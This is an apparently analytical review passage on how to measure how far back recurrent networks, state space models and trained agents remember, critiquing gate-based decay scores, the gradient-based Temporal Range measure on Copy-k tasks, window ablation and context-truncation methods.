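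In *Understanding Recurrent Neural State Using Memory Signatures*, Koppula, Sim and Chin (2018) froze LSTM and GRU models trained to predict text one character at a time, then trained a separate neural-network decoder for each lag and layer to recover earlier characters from the state. Recall fell steadily with lag and rose with state size. It also fell in the deeper layers of their language models. Doubling the depth of the decoders there improved accuracy by less than 5%, so weak decoders probably explain little of that drop. But neighbouring letters are correlated, so a decoder can sometimes guess an old letter, such as the "q" before a "u", from a newer one that the state still holds. To show that the state retained the old letter itself, the decoder would have to do better than a guess based on the later letters alone.

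Koppula and colleagues also found that how well a model remembered a character correlated poorly with how well it predicted that character. It remembered "q" well but was bad at predicting when one would come, and the reverse was true of "y". The model may still have used its memory of "q", because a past "q" could help it predict other letters. The hand-built network with seven slots is a clearer example of unused memory, since it retains the digit at lag 6 but never uses it.

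### Reading decay rates from weights and gates

In the 0.9 model, we can read the decay factor directly from the equation. Writing 0.9^k as e^(−k/T) gives T = −1/ln 0.9, or about 9.5 steps. After T steps, an input's influence has fallen to 37% of its original strength. T is close to the average lag of 9 steps, but it is a different quantity.

Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, apply the same formula to LSTMs. Each LSTM unit has a forget gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the stored value at every step. If the gate stays at f, the timescale is −1/ln f. Their derivation assumes that inputs after the starting point are zero and that no information returns to the unit through the network's other connections. On real sequences, they estimate the timescale from the gate's average value. They also built a model with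 timescales fixed in advance. In one layer, a fifth of the units had timescales above 20 steps, some of them in the thousands. This improved predictions, especially for rare words.

These timescales can be badly wrong as measurements, though. Suppose a gate repeatedly stays at 1 for nine steps and drops to 0 on the tenth. Its average is 0.9, so the formula gives 9.5 steps, as it does for the 0.9 model. But this unit keeps a value perfectly until the gate drops, then loses it completely. Feedback can cause the opposite error. A unit whose forget gate is always 0 has a timescale of zero, yet it can hold a value indefinitely if its output returns to it as an input at the next step.

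Decay rates read from a weight matrix have a similar problem, as the seven-slot network shows. The usual decay factors for a linear system are the eigenvalues of its update matrix, the factors by which the matrix scales vectors whose direction it leaves unchanged. For a row of slots like this one, every eigenvalue is zero, so the implied timescale is also zero, even though the network holds each digit intact for six steps.

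In many state space models, the gate values change from step to step. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025) shows that the weight on a past token is the product of the gate values at every step since, and proves that such models give nearer tokens more weight than distant ones. This product resembles a derivative, but it isn't the full derivative if the gates depend on the inputs, because changing an old input then also changes how fast the memory decays. *HiPPO Zoo* (Goffinet, Hanks and Carlson, 2026) makes this dependence explicit in a model that assigns each input a salience. How far a past input has faded depends on the total salience since it arrived, so it can fade less over a hundred uninformative inputs than over a few informative ones, and no fixed number of steps describes the model's memory.

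Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, tested a gate-based score by intervening on the model. They gave Falcon Mamba 7B, a state space language model, a list of statements such as "Mike likes Sara", then repeated the start of one ("Mike likes") for it to complete. Each of the model's channels has its own small state with several components. For each component, they multiplied together the gate values from the second token to the last one before the query. If the product was at least 0.7 for more than 70% of a channel's components, they classed it as a long-memory channel. (The 0.9 model would reach 0.7 over three updates, but not over four.)

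They then took the three layers with the most long-memory channels and set those channels' gates to zero while the model read the first statement. Recall of that statement fell sharply, whereas zeroing the gates of an equal number of randomly chosen channels made little difference. That contrast is less informative than it looks, because anything a fast-fading channel stored about the first statement would have disappeared before the query anyway. The drop is still good evidence that the model's answers depend on the channels the score picked out. The effect also appeared in a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba, though a strong effect required intervening on more layers.

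The score sorts channels into two groups but doesn't measure a length in steps, and its threshold becomes stricter as the text grows. Eight statements take about 32 tokens, so a product of 0.7 requires gates that average roughly 0.989. With 128 statements, they must average 0.9993. The score also doesn't account for how strongly a channel writes each token into its state or whether later layers read it, so a channel could score highly without storing anything useful. The intervention accounts for both factors, which can't be determined from the gates alone.

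### Why the answers differ

These are the results for the 0.9 model:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average lag, weighted by derivatives | 90/10 | 9 steps |
| Time for influence to fall to 37% | −1/ln 0.9 | 9.5 steps |
| Time for the effect of a replaced past to halve | ln 0.5/ln 0.9, rounded up | 7 steps |
| Window holding 95% of the influence | ln 0.05/ln 0.9, rounded up | 29 inputs |
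| Window preserving 95% of the output's variance | ln 0.05/ln 0.81, rounded up | 15 inputs |
| Linear recall at lag k | (0.9^k)²/(1/0.19) | 0.19·0.81^k |
| Linear recall, summed over all lags | 0.19/(1 − 0.81) | 1 |
| State size | Count of numbers in h(t) | 1 |

All of these are correct, because each follows exactly from the same equation, but one should not be used in place of another. For example, an engineer who used the average lag of 9 as a cutoff and kept the inputs at lags 0 to 9 would retain only 65% of the influence.

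For this model, the 95% window is about three times as long as the average lag, but that ratio holds only for this kind of decay. A perfect Copy-10 model has an average lag of 10 and needs a window of 11 inputs. A conversion factor worked out on one model can therefore fail on another, and a trained network's profile may have neither shape.

### What an average lag hides

Suppose a model gives equal weight to the inputs at lags 1 and 19 and ignores all the others. Its average lag is 10, the same as for a perfect Copy-10 model, although the input at lag 10 has no influence on it. Keeping only the last 11 inputs would preserve the only input that affects the Copy-10 model, but would remove half of the influence on the two-lag model. The standard deviation of the lag would distinguish them, since it is 9 steps for the two-lag model and 0 for Copy-10. But the average and standard deviation together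 barely distinguish the two-lag model from the 0.9 model, whose influence fades smoothly, with an average lag of 9 and a standard deviation of 9.5.

Faint influence from far away also distorts an average, as the stray points in the hand-built network did, but it can have little effect on a median. If a model puts 98% of its weight at lag 3 and spreads the other 2% evenly over lags 0 to 1,000, its average lag is 12.9 and its median lag is 3. Neither number is enough to determine whether the faint influence matters, because that depends on what the output is used for.

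The problem is worse when influence fades polynomially instead of exponentially, as it can in the architecture proposed in *Sessa* (2026), which feeds its earlier outputs back through attention. The paper isolates one token's influence by setting the first input to 1 and every later input to 0. Each later output is then a fraction of a weighted average of the earlier outputs. If that fraction is one half and the weights are equal, the first input still has 5.6% of its original strength after 100 steps, compared with 0.003% in the 0.9 model.

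With profiles like this, the average lag may not converge as the sequence gets longer. If the weight at lag k is 1/(1 + k)², about 61% of the influence comes from the current input, however long the sequence. But the average lag is 2.2 over 100 inputs and 5.0 over 10,000, and it keeps growing.

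## Does a gradient measure find the lag in a delayed-recall task?

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested Temporal Range in December 2025 by training reinforcement-learning agents on Copy-k and comparing the scores with k. They conclude that the measure scales with the true lag. This is loosely true, since agents trained on longer lags mostly get higher scores. But on Copy-1, where the correct score is 1, the scores run from 8.4 to 12.3. Even a perfect agent would have scored far above 1 because of how the published formula counts steps.

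### How the score is computed

The calculation uses a window of T consecutive steps. At each step the agent produces an output vector, such as one score per action. The notation |J(s, t)| means a matrix norm of the derivative of the output at step s with respect to the input at step t.

1. For each input t, average |J(s, t)| over all the later outputs in the window, from s = t + 1 to s = T. This average is the input's weight, w(t).
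2. Give input t a lag of T − t, its distance from the end of the window.
3. Average the lags, using the weights:

Temporal Range = Σ w(t)·(T − t) / Σ w(t)

The current input never counts, because the outputs in the first step start at t + 1. Multiplying all the outputs by a constant, or changing the units of the inputs, multiplies every weight by the same factor, so the score doesn't change. The calculation needs only the agent's derivatives, so the game can be a black box.

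If the agent is a black box too, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest training a small LEM network on the same task and measuring that instead. Their own CartPole results are a reason to be wary of this. The GRU scores 1.9 and LEM scores 9.9, so using LEM as a stand-in would have overestimated the GRU's score by eight steps.

### What the axioms prove

The formula descends from a measure for graph networks. Bamberger and colleagues wanted a number for how far away the nodes are that influence a given node's output, and they began by listing properties the number should have. For linear maps with one value per node, these are:

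- **Locality.** The range at a node depends only on influences that reach that node.
- **Unit interaction.** If the output simply copies the input of one node at distance r, the range is r.
- **Additivity.** The ranges of separate influences add up.
- **Homogeneity.** Doubling the strength of every influence doubles the range.

The only formula that satisfies all four properties is the sum of each influence's strength times its distance. This follows because any linear map is a sum of single influences, unit interaction fixes the value of each one, and the remaining properties determine how to combine them. Because the result is a total, ten neighbours at distance 1 give a range of 10. To get an average distance instead, Bamberger and colleagues replace additivity and homogeneity with a rule that the range of a combination is the weighted average of the ranges of its parts. The formula then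 becomes the same sum divided by the total strength.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues extend this to time by replacing distance with lag, and the absolute value with a matrix norm so that inputs and outputs can be vectors. They show that if the last output in the window is a linear function of the inputs, y(T) = Σ B(t)·x(t), then the only average satisfying the axioms is Σ ‖B(t)‖·(T − t) / Σ ‖B(t)‖.

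The averaging rule, as printed in both papers, contradicts itself. For an output equal to twice the input at lag 1 plus the input at lag 4, weighting the two inputs 2 to 1 gives an average of 2. But "twice the input at lag 1" is also a single map with a range of 1, and averaging it equally with the other part, whose range is 4, gives 2.5. Weighting each part by its total strength, as the final formula already does, removes the contradiction, and the uniqueness result then holds.

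A uniqueness theorem doesn't justify averaging, because the averaging rule is one of its axioms. The median lag also equals k when all the influence is at lag k, and the theorem excludes it only because medians don't combine like averages.

The bigger problem is that the theorem covers a single output at the end of the window, while the experiments use the formula with the extra averaging over later outputs. The two formulas can give different scores even when only the last output is nonzero. If that output depends equally on the inputs at lags 1 and 9, the theorem's formula gives 5 and the experimental formula gives 1.8. The experimental formula averages the lag-9 input's influence over nine later outputs, eight of which are zero, so that input gets a ninth of the weight of the lag-1 input. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues use the theorem to justify the averaged weights, but those weights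 break the rule from which the theorem follows.

### What the agents scored

*POPGym* (Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues, 2023) calls Copy-k "Repeat Previous" and uses a version with four possible values, in which the agent has to answer at every step. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used k = 1, 3, 5 and 10. They trained a GRU, an LSTM, LEM and LinOSS (a state space model built from oscillators) for 10 million steps each, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the agent's behaviour. The networks were of matching size, and LEM had a hidden state of 128. Their list of settings gives a 32-step window for the derivatives.

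Each cell below gives the Temporal Range, with the agent's normalised return (at best 1) in brackets.

| True lag | GRU | LEM | LinOSS | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 (0.98) | 10.6 (0.98) | 11.1 (0.85) | 12.3 (0.44) |
| 3 | 7.9 (0.95) | 12.1 (0.82) | 13.3 (0.46) | 17.3 (0.39) |
| 5 | 10.5 (0.65) | 15.1 (0.46) | 14.7 (0.39) | 17.3 (0.33) |
| 10 | 12.2 (0.47) | 16.6 (0.52) | 16.7 (0.51) | 15.9 (0.41) |

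Taken at face value, the Temporal Range scores rank 20 of the 24 pairs of lags correctly, with six pairs for each architecture. They rank all six correctly for LEM and LinOSS, five for the GRU, which scores slightly lower on Copy-3 than on Copy-1, and only three for the LSTM.

Temporal Range's scores are wrong in nearly every case. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues report the average gap between the score and the true lag, k. The gap is 7.4 to 11.3 steps at k = 1, 4.9 to 14.3 at k = 3, 5.5 to 12.3 at k = 5 and 2.3 to 6.7 at k = 10. The errors are smaller at k = 10 because the scores are mostly between 8 and 17 whatever the task, so they are closer to a lag of 10 than to the shorter lags. A measure that always returned 12 would have errors of 11, 9, 7 and 2. Their average, 7.3, is lower than Temporal Range's average error for every architecture except the GRU.

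The score also depends more on the architecture than on the lag. The GRU and LSTM scores differ by 9.4 steps on Copy-3, while no architecture's score changes by more than 6 steps between Copy-1 and Copy-10. So a score of 12 could come from an LSTM trained on a one-step lag or a GRU trained on a ten-step lag. Comparing scores across architectures is one of the measure's proposed uses, but it gives little information about which model has the longer memory.

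The paper's caption describes strong performance from all architectures after tuning, which is hard to reconcile with an LSTM's return of 0.44 on a task with a lag of one step. Morad and colleagues keep the total reward per game between −1 and 1. If the normalised return is a simple rescaling of that total, and a wrong answer loses as much reward as a right one gains, then the return is the share of correct answers and guessing gets 0.25. On that reading, the agents trained on Copy-10 are right about half the time, so they do better than guessing but have not learned the task.

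The cause may be the training method. In experiments by Morad and colleagues, thirteen models trained with PPO earned nearly the same reward in some games, including one where the agent has to play back a shuffled deck of cards. An agent with no memory did about as well as the others. Morad and colleagues suspect PPO rather than the models. Whatever the cause, we don't know what the right score is for agents that fail Copy-10.

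If we keep only agents with a return of at least 0.8, five of the sixteen remain: the GRU and LEM on Copy-1 and Copy-3, and LinOSS on Copy-1. We can therefore compare lags only for the GRU and LEM. LEM's scores are in the right order. The GRU's are in the wrong order, although they differ by less than the spread between its Copy-1 runs. With only these two comparisons, there is very weak support for a claim about scaling.

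Bamberger and colleagues had the same difficulty with real graph tasks, which no model solves perfectly, so they compared architectures to see whether the better ones have longer ranges. On an image-labelling task they do. The best network reaches about 10 hops, and simpler ones reach 2 or 3. On two tasks about peptides, the longer-range networks did worse, which suggests that those tasks are mostly local. On Copy-1 and Copy-3, the four architectures' ranking by return is the exact reverse of their ranking by Temporal Range. The best copiers have the lowest Temporal Range scores, as you'd hope for tasks with short lags, and the architectures that fail have the highest.

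The control tasks also have problems. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say that Temporal Range stays small when the agent can see everything it needs. In one passage they give about 3 for LEM on CartPole and cite their results table, but the table lists 9.9. In another they give around 10 for both LEM and the LSTM, which matches the table. Only the GRU has a small score on ordinary CartPole. LinOSS scores 12.4 there, and just 12.5 when they hide the positions of the cart and pole so that the agent does need memory.

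### How much of the error comes from the formula

The paper includes a proof that Temporal Range equals k exactly on Copy-k. It assumes that the agent gives one answer, at the last step of the window, and that all its earlier outputs are zero. Only one input then has any weight, and its lag from the end of the window is also its lag from the answer. (There is a slip in the same passage: with the averaged weights, the unnormalised total comes out as ‖U‖, the size of the copied signal, and not k times ‖U‖.)

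But agents playing Copy-k answer at every step. The paper has no calculation for that case. The one below starts with a window small enough to work through by hand.

When T = 4, a perfect Copy-1 agent's outputs at steps 2, 3 and 4 copy the inputs at steps 1, 2 and 3. The derivative of each of these outputs with respect to the input it copies has size 1.

| Input | Later outputs | How many it affects | Weight | Lag from the end |
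|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 3 |
| Step 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Step 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The weighted lags add up to 3 and the weights to 1.83, so the score is 1.64. Every input affected an output exactly one step later, but the formula recorded the first input at lag 3 because it measures from the end of the window rather than from the affected output.

In general, the input at step t affects the output at step t + k, provided that this lies inside the window. Its weight is 1/(T − t) and its lag is T − t, so it adds exactly 1 to the top of the fraction. There are T − k such inputs. The bottom of the fraction is 1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/(T − 1). Writing H(n) for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, with H(0) = 0, a perfect copier scores

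(T − k) / (H(T − 1) − H(k − 1))

For the 32-step window, this gives 7.7, 11.5, 13.9 and 18.4 at k = 1, 3, 5 and 10. The values increase with k, as they should, but each is 6.7 to 8.9 steps too high.

The score also depends on the length of the window, even when the agent's memory stays the same. A perfect Copy-1 agent scores 4.5 with a window of 16 steps, 7.7 with 32, 13.3 with 64 and 23.4 with 128.

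This accounts for most of the error on Copy-1. The GRU, which nearly solves the task, is off by 7.4 steps, and a perfect agent would still be off by 6.7. LEM is off by 9.6 steps, and the extra 2.9 could be stray influence from older inputs. On Copy-10, a perfect agent would be off by 8.4 steps, more than any of the four agents that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained, so the reported calibration error would have been worse if their agents had learned the task properly.

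By the same arithmetic, a score near 16 could also mean that an agent's influence is spread evenly over all the lags in a 32-step window, which gives a Temporal Range of exactly 16. LEM's score rises from Copy-1 to Copy-10, while its return falls by nearly half. The score could rise because LEM looks further back or because it fails to learn which input matters. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues describe LEM's plotted influence profiles as peaking near the required lag, which favours the first explanation. If the profiles do peak there, the location of the peak would be a better estimate of k than the reported average.

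### Mean or maximum

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also tried assigning each input its largest derivative instead of the mean of its derivatives. The scores were then around 15 to 19 on nearly every task, which they explain by saying that the largest derivatives tend to be similar across tasks. They chose the mean because it separates tasks better.

The formula predicts the bunching without any such similarity. With the maximum, every input that a perfect copier uses gets the same weight. These inputs are at distances k to T − 1 from the end of the window, so the score is their midpoint, (T − 1 + k)/2.

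| True lag | Perfect copier, mean | Perfect copier, maximum | Reported with the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 | 16.0 | 15.5 to 16.0 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 17.0 | 15.4 to 18.9 |
| 5 | 13.9 | 18.0 | 15.8 to 18.8 |
| 10 | 18.4 | 20.5 | 17.4 to 18.1 |

The match at k = 1 is close, even for the LSTM, which never learned the task. A model can get this score without learning the task because, whenever the previous input has more influence than any older one, every input in the window has the same maximum and the score is 16. The speed at which the rest of the profile fades makes no difference. Many agents meet this condition, including most that balance a pole, and all four architectures score between 15.9 and 16.4 on CartPole. The close match at k = 1 is also good evidence that the window was 32 steps long and that the code measures lags from the window's end.

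So the mean is the better choice, but only because it gives less weight to inputs far from the end of the window. This reduces the error from counting lags in the wrong place but doesn't remove it.

### Where the calculation doesn't fit

All of this assumes a constant profile, meaning that an input's influence depends on how long ago it came and not on where it falls in the window. This is reasonable for Copy-k, where all steps are alike, and averaging over many games should smooth out most differences between steps.

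With a constant profile, Temporal Range is a weighted average of the scores that perfect copiers would get at each lag. The lowest of those is the Copy-1 score, 7.7, so no agent with a constant profile can score less. Even an agent that based its decisions almost entirely on the current observation, gave the previous one a tiny weight, and ignored everything older would score 7.7. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues state that an agent which uses only its last m observations scores at most m − 1, which would be 1 for this agent. LEM's 9.9 on CartPole is therefore weak evidence of a long history, since an agent that looks back a single step would get 7.7.

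The GRU scores below this floor, with 1.9 on CartPole, 4.4 on the version with hidden positions and 3.7 on Repeat First. Counting the current input lowers the floor only to 6.9, which is still above all three scores. Either the code departs from the published formula or the GRU's sensitivity changes systematically over the window, with late inputs mattering far more than early ones.

With the maximum in place of the mean, the GRU scores 16.1 on CartPole. An input with n later outputs has a mean derivative between 1/n of its maximum and the maximum itself. In a 32-step window, a maximum-based score of 16.1 therefore requires a mean-based score of at least 31/(32 − 16.1), or 1.95, whatever the profile. The reported value is 1.85. The gap is tiny, and the two figures may come from different runs. But even a score of 1.95 would require a very strange agent, with about half of the peak influence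 on the second-to-last input in the window, half on the first, and none on the inputs between them. A difference in the code or in the runs is therefore the more likely explanation.

I can't find a simple change to the formula that explains all the scores. If the code differentiated only the last output, a score of 1.9 on CartPole would be easy to get, but that wouldn't explain why the maximum-based scores cluster at 16. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had posted a version of the paper by January 2026 that gives the address of an anonymous code repository. The loop that averages the derivatives in that code should show what was computed.

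The GRU's result on Copy-3 is also puzzling, and it matters more for the measure. The agent's return is 0.95, so it must be using the input at lag 3. But it scores 7.9, while a perfect copier would score 11.5. With a constant profile, a score that low requires lag 3 to have at most 9% of the total influence and lag 1 to have nearly all the rest. The maximum-based score also suggests that lag 1 dominates. It is 15.9, close to the 16 expected from an agent most sensitive to the previous input, while a perfect copier would get 17.

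Saturation could produce this low score by shrinking the derivative with respect to the decisive input until small derivatives with respect to the most recent input dominate the average. If so, the problem is using derivatives at all, and changing how the formula counts lags would not fix it. This explanation is uncertain because the GRU also scored below the floor elsewhere, and whatever caused those scores may have lowered this one too.

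Another check is the LSTM on Repeat First, the only agent with a perfect return (1.00). Its Temporal Range is 12.5. If the window begins at the start of the game and the agent remembers the first observation throughout, only that observation has any influence, and the score should be 31. If the window begins later, the first observation lies outside it and nothing inside should matter. Neither case gives 12.5. The agent may also be repeating its own last answer, if its observations include its previous action, as Morad and colleagues assume for their tasks, so the right score for this agent is unknown.

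### Counting from each output

The error in the counting has a simple remedy: measure each lag from the output that the input affected.

Σ (s − t)·|J(s, t)| / Σ |J(s, t)|, summed over all pairs in which s is later than t

For a perfect copier, every nonzero term has s − t = k, so the result is k for any window longer than k. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues already compute the derivatives for all these pairs, so correcting the published scores would only require summing those derivatives differently.

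The original graph measure already worked this way. Bamberger and colleagues compute the average distance separately for each output node, measured from that node, then average over nodes. One of their synthetic tasks is the graph version of Copy-k, in which the correct output at each node is the mean of the inputs exactly k hops away. All the influence on a node then comes from distance k, and the range they compute on a grid rises linearly with k. When they change the task to the mean of everything within k hops, the range still rises linearly but less steeply, as it should for an average distance. The measure lost this property when Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues adapted it to time, because they pooled the outputs first and then measured from the end of the window.

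The remedy has a drawback for models with long, fading memories. Below are the scores under different rules, in a 32-step window, for two perfect copiers and the 0.9 model. Over an unlimited history, the 0.9 model's average lag is 10, excluding the current input.

| Rule | Copy-1 | Copy-10 | 0.9 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over later outputs, lag from the window's end (published) | 7.7 | 18.4 | 12.9 |
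| Maximum over later outputs, lag from the window's end | 16.0 | 20.5 | 16.0 |
| Last output only | 1 | 10 | 8.8 |
| All pairs, lag from each output | 1 | 10 | 6.6 |

Counting from each output gives 6.6 for the fading model because the early outputs in the window have few inputs before them. For example, the window has no input ten steps before the output at step 5. Using only the last output avoids most of this problem, but the estimate is noisier because it uses fewer derivatives. Giving every output its own 31 earlier inputs would also raise the figure to 8.8, and a longer history would bring it closer to 10.

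## Does cutting off the past recover the span better?

A more direct way to find out how far back a trained model looks is to take the older inputs away and see when its performance suffers. Window ablation does this without any derivatives:

1. Choose a window length, m.
2. At each step, reset the model's state and run the model on the last m inputs only.
3. Keep the output for the current step, discard the state and move on.
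4. Score these outputs in the same way as the outputs of an uninterrupted run.
5. Repeat for other values of m, and look for the smallest window that does about as well as the full history.

Because the window includes the current input, a lag of k needs a window of k + 1. The hand-built network with seven slots therefore needs 4 inputs if we score its choices and 6 if we score its exact points. Nearer inputs don't lower this result, although they do lower an average lag. But the method finds only the far edge of the span, so a model that uses only lags 1 and 19 needs 20 inputs, the same as one that uses every lag up to 19.

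### The best windows on Copy-k

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues ran window ablations on their agents, using windows of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 inputs. The table shows the window at which each agent scored highest.

| Task | Inputs needed | Smallest sufficient window tested | GRU | LEM | LinOSS | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Copy-3 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
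| Copy-5 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Copy-10 | 11 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

No agent does best with a window too short to contain the answer, and in 12 of the 16 cases the best window is the smallest one tested that contains it. This holds for the LSTM on all four tasks, although it learned none of them well. Subtracting one from each best window gives an estimated lag, which is off by 3.0 steps on average, compared with 8.5 for Temporal Range. More than half of the 3.0-step error comes from the choice of windows, since even the smallest tested window that contains the answer gives an estimate 2 steps too high on Copy-5 and 5 too high on Copy-10. The average error is weak evidence because the four lags are so short that a measure that always returned 4 would be off by only 2.75 steps. The best windows also grow with the lag, which is better evidence.

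Testing windows that double in length can only narrow the lag to a range. If 8 inputs are too few and 16 are enough, the lag could be anything from 8 to 15. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues describe the GRU's Temporal Range of about 12 on Copy-10 as remarkably well aligned with the task, and they attribute the gap between 12 and the peak at 16 to the sparse windows. But a Temporal Range of 8 or 15 would also fit that peak. On Copy-1, where the tested windows are closest together, the two methods clearly disagree. Adding one to each Temporal Range gives windows of 9 to 13 inputs, while the best windows were 2 and 4.

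On every task, at least one agent's peak score is exactly 1. On Copy-10 that agent is LinOSS, whose normalised return without a window is 0.51. So a score of 1 seems to mean the best windowed result on that task, not perfect play.

The scores also seem to fall again as the window grows. On Copy-1, the GRU scores 1 with two inputs but averages only 0.585 over all seven windows. Its average over the five windows from 4 to 64 is therefore at most 0.62, even if it scored 0 with a single input. All five contain the answer, and the GRU is nearly perfect when it plays without interruption. On Copy-10, LinOSS averages at most 0.47 over the two windows longer than its best one. Either longer windows hurt these agents or something differs between the windowed and uninterrupted runs. Either way, the last step of the procedure is harder to apply because it assumes that performance levels off.

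Another weakness appears on Repeat First, where LEM gets its best score with a window of one input, perhaps by repeating its own previous answer. Shortening the window cuts off the network's internal memory, but the agent can still carry information forward through its own actions.

### Choosing a window from the score

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also tested whether engineers can use Temporal Range to decide how much history to keep. They applied the score from a LEM agent with a hidden state of 128 to LEM agents with a hidden state of 512. The recommended window was the score plus one, rounded up, and a second test used half that window. They scaled performance from 0 to 1 using the lowest and highest values from all training runs.

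| Task | Inputs needed | No window | Recommended window | Half window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-3 | 4 | 0.934 | 0.970 (14 inputs) | 0.838 (7 inputs) |
| Copy-10 | 11 | 0.561 | 0.979 (18 inputs) | 0.052 (9 inputs) |
| CartPole with hidden positions and noise | Unknown | 0.474 | 0.953 (14 inputs) | 0.637 (7 inputs) |

They conclude that going below the recommended window loses critical information. The two copying tasks suggest instead that performance collapses when the window no longer contains the answer, not when it drops below the measured range. On Copy-3, half the recommended window is 7 inputs, which still includes the one at lag 3, and performance stays at 0.84. On Copy-10, half is 9 inputs, which stops short of lag 10, and performance falls to 0.05.

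Copy-3 drops by 0.13 when the window shrinks from 14 inputs to 7, and losing the answer can't be the cause. The agent may make some use of older inputs, or it may work less well soon after a reset.

The Copy-10 result is a weak check on the score itself, because any score above 9 and up to 19 would have produced a recommended window that contains the answer and a half window that doesn't. Windows of 10 and 11 inputs would have tested the score much more precisely.

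Retention is performance with the recommended window divided by performance without one. The reported values are 104% on Copy-3, 174% on Copy-10 and 201% on CartPole. The last two are high mainly because the agents did poorly without a window. On CartPole, retention is 134% even with the half window, so a value above 100% doesn't show that the window kept everything useful.

It is unclear why agents would play so much better in a regime they never trained in. Old inputs may clutter the state, in which case frequent resets would help. The comparison may also be uneven. During training, PPO agents choose actions partly at random to explore. If the baseline includes this randomness and the windowed trials don't, part of the gain has nothing to do with memory. Running the windowed code with a window as long as the whole game would show whether the comparison is uneven, because the result should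 match uninterrupted play.

### A history the model has never seen

The main objection to window ablation is that it tests the model on inputs unlike its training data. In CartPole, a freshly reset state normally occurs only at the start of a game, when the pole is almost upright. Window ablation combines a fresh state with a pole that is already leaning. If the agent then drops the pole, it may have needed the missing observations, or it may never have learned what to do in that situation.

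Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues report that performance on CartPole drops when the agent sees only the current observation, and they suspect that the unfamiliar input is the cause. But the GRU scores 1 with every window, and the LSTM also does best with a single observation. LEM does best with four, so its drop could mean either that it uses earlier observations or that its state takes a few steps to settle.

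Unfamiliar inputs can produce much stranger curves. *IntentTwin* (2026) reports results for a language model fine-tuned to predict what a web user will do next. The experiment varied only the maximum prompt length, keeping the trained model and the 992 test cases fixed.

| Prompt limit (tokens) | Exact action correct | Loss on the list of candidate actions |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 38.0% | 3.21 |
| 384 | 37.4% | 3.20 |
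| 768 | 43.4% | 1.67 |
| 1,024 | 9.7% | 1.07 |
| 2,048 | 74.5% | 0.03 |

Accuracy is lower with 1,024 tokens than with 768, but far higher with the full 2,048, the length used in training. An experimenter who stopped at 1,024 would conclude that 768 tokens are enough and more do harm. The loss, which measures how little probability the model gives to the correct candidate, falls steadily as the prompt gets longer, so the dip in accuracy can't simply mean that the longer prompt contained less useful information. These results come from a single trained model, but they show why an ablation should cover the whole range of lengths and use more than one score.

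### Putting something in place of the past

An experimenter can replace old inputs with others from the same source instead of deleting them. The window then begins from a state the model might have reached. For a recurrent model, this means loading the state left by an unrelated sequence.

In the earlier example of the 0.9 model with inputs averaging 5, replacing all but the last ten inputs with zeros shifted the output by about 17. Starting instead from the state left by another sequence of the same kind gives a typical error of only 1.1. Filling the past with fives gives a slightly smaller error, 0.8, because it doesn't add the other sequence's random variation.

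A borrowed state also carries information from the sequence it came from. A Copy-10 agent with a window of nine inputs would confidently output a symbol from that sequence instead of the current one. With four equally likely symbols, it would be right only a quarter of the time, the same as guessing, so its accuracy would still correctly show that the window is too short. The experimenter should average over many borrowed states so that no single one determines the result.

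Transformers have no running state to borrow, but deleting older text can change the position assigned to each remaining token. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoided this by feeding in the whole text and blocking attention to the older part. They looked for the shortest recent context from which a language model still predicts the true next token, with a probability at least 0.2 above that of the second most likely token. They used Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, and kept only cases that the models predicted correctly and confidently. For 75–80% of sequences between 1,000 and 7,000 tokens long, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough.

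Older inputs can still change the models' scores without changing their choice, as in the seven-slot network. When Vakilian and colleagues instead required the whole predicted distribution to stay close to the original, the models needed more context. Under their looser limit, a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.2, short contexts were still the most common. Under the stricter limit of 0.1, the required lengths spread out and partly formed a U shape, with many sequences needing either very little context or nearly all of it.

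### When a long span does harm

*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, by Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, turns the effect of removing early context into a curve. Number the inputs from 0 to T, and let q be the model's probabilities for the next token. Effective Remembrance at position t is

EffRem(t) = d(q given inputs 0 to T, q given inputs t to T)

The distance d is the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if no symbol has a nonzero probability in both. For a perfect Copy-10 model with four equally likely symbols, the curve should be 0 as long as the last 11 inputs remain. The lag would be given by the point where fewer remain and the curve jumps to 0.75, the distance between a prediction with all its probability on one symbol and an even guess over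 four.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu applied the measure to recurrent language models. They tested Mamba models trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens on text of 8,192 tokens, and gated linear attention models trained on sequences of 512 tokens on text of 2,048. In the models that fail on long inputs, removing only the earliest tokens changed the prediction substantially, although tokens that far back should hardly matter in ordinary text. The effect was strong in the largest Mamba-2 model, which has 1.3 billion parameters. Two other ways of comparing the predictions gave curves of much the same shape.

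These models use a long span of past tokens, and this makes their predictions worse. A high Effective Remembrance shows only that the early tokens change the output, not that the output contains useful information about them. Cutting the text near its start also leaves a sequence far longer than any in training, so the measure compares two predictions that may both be poor.

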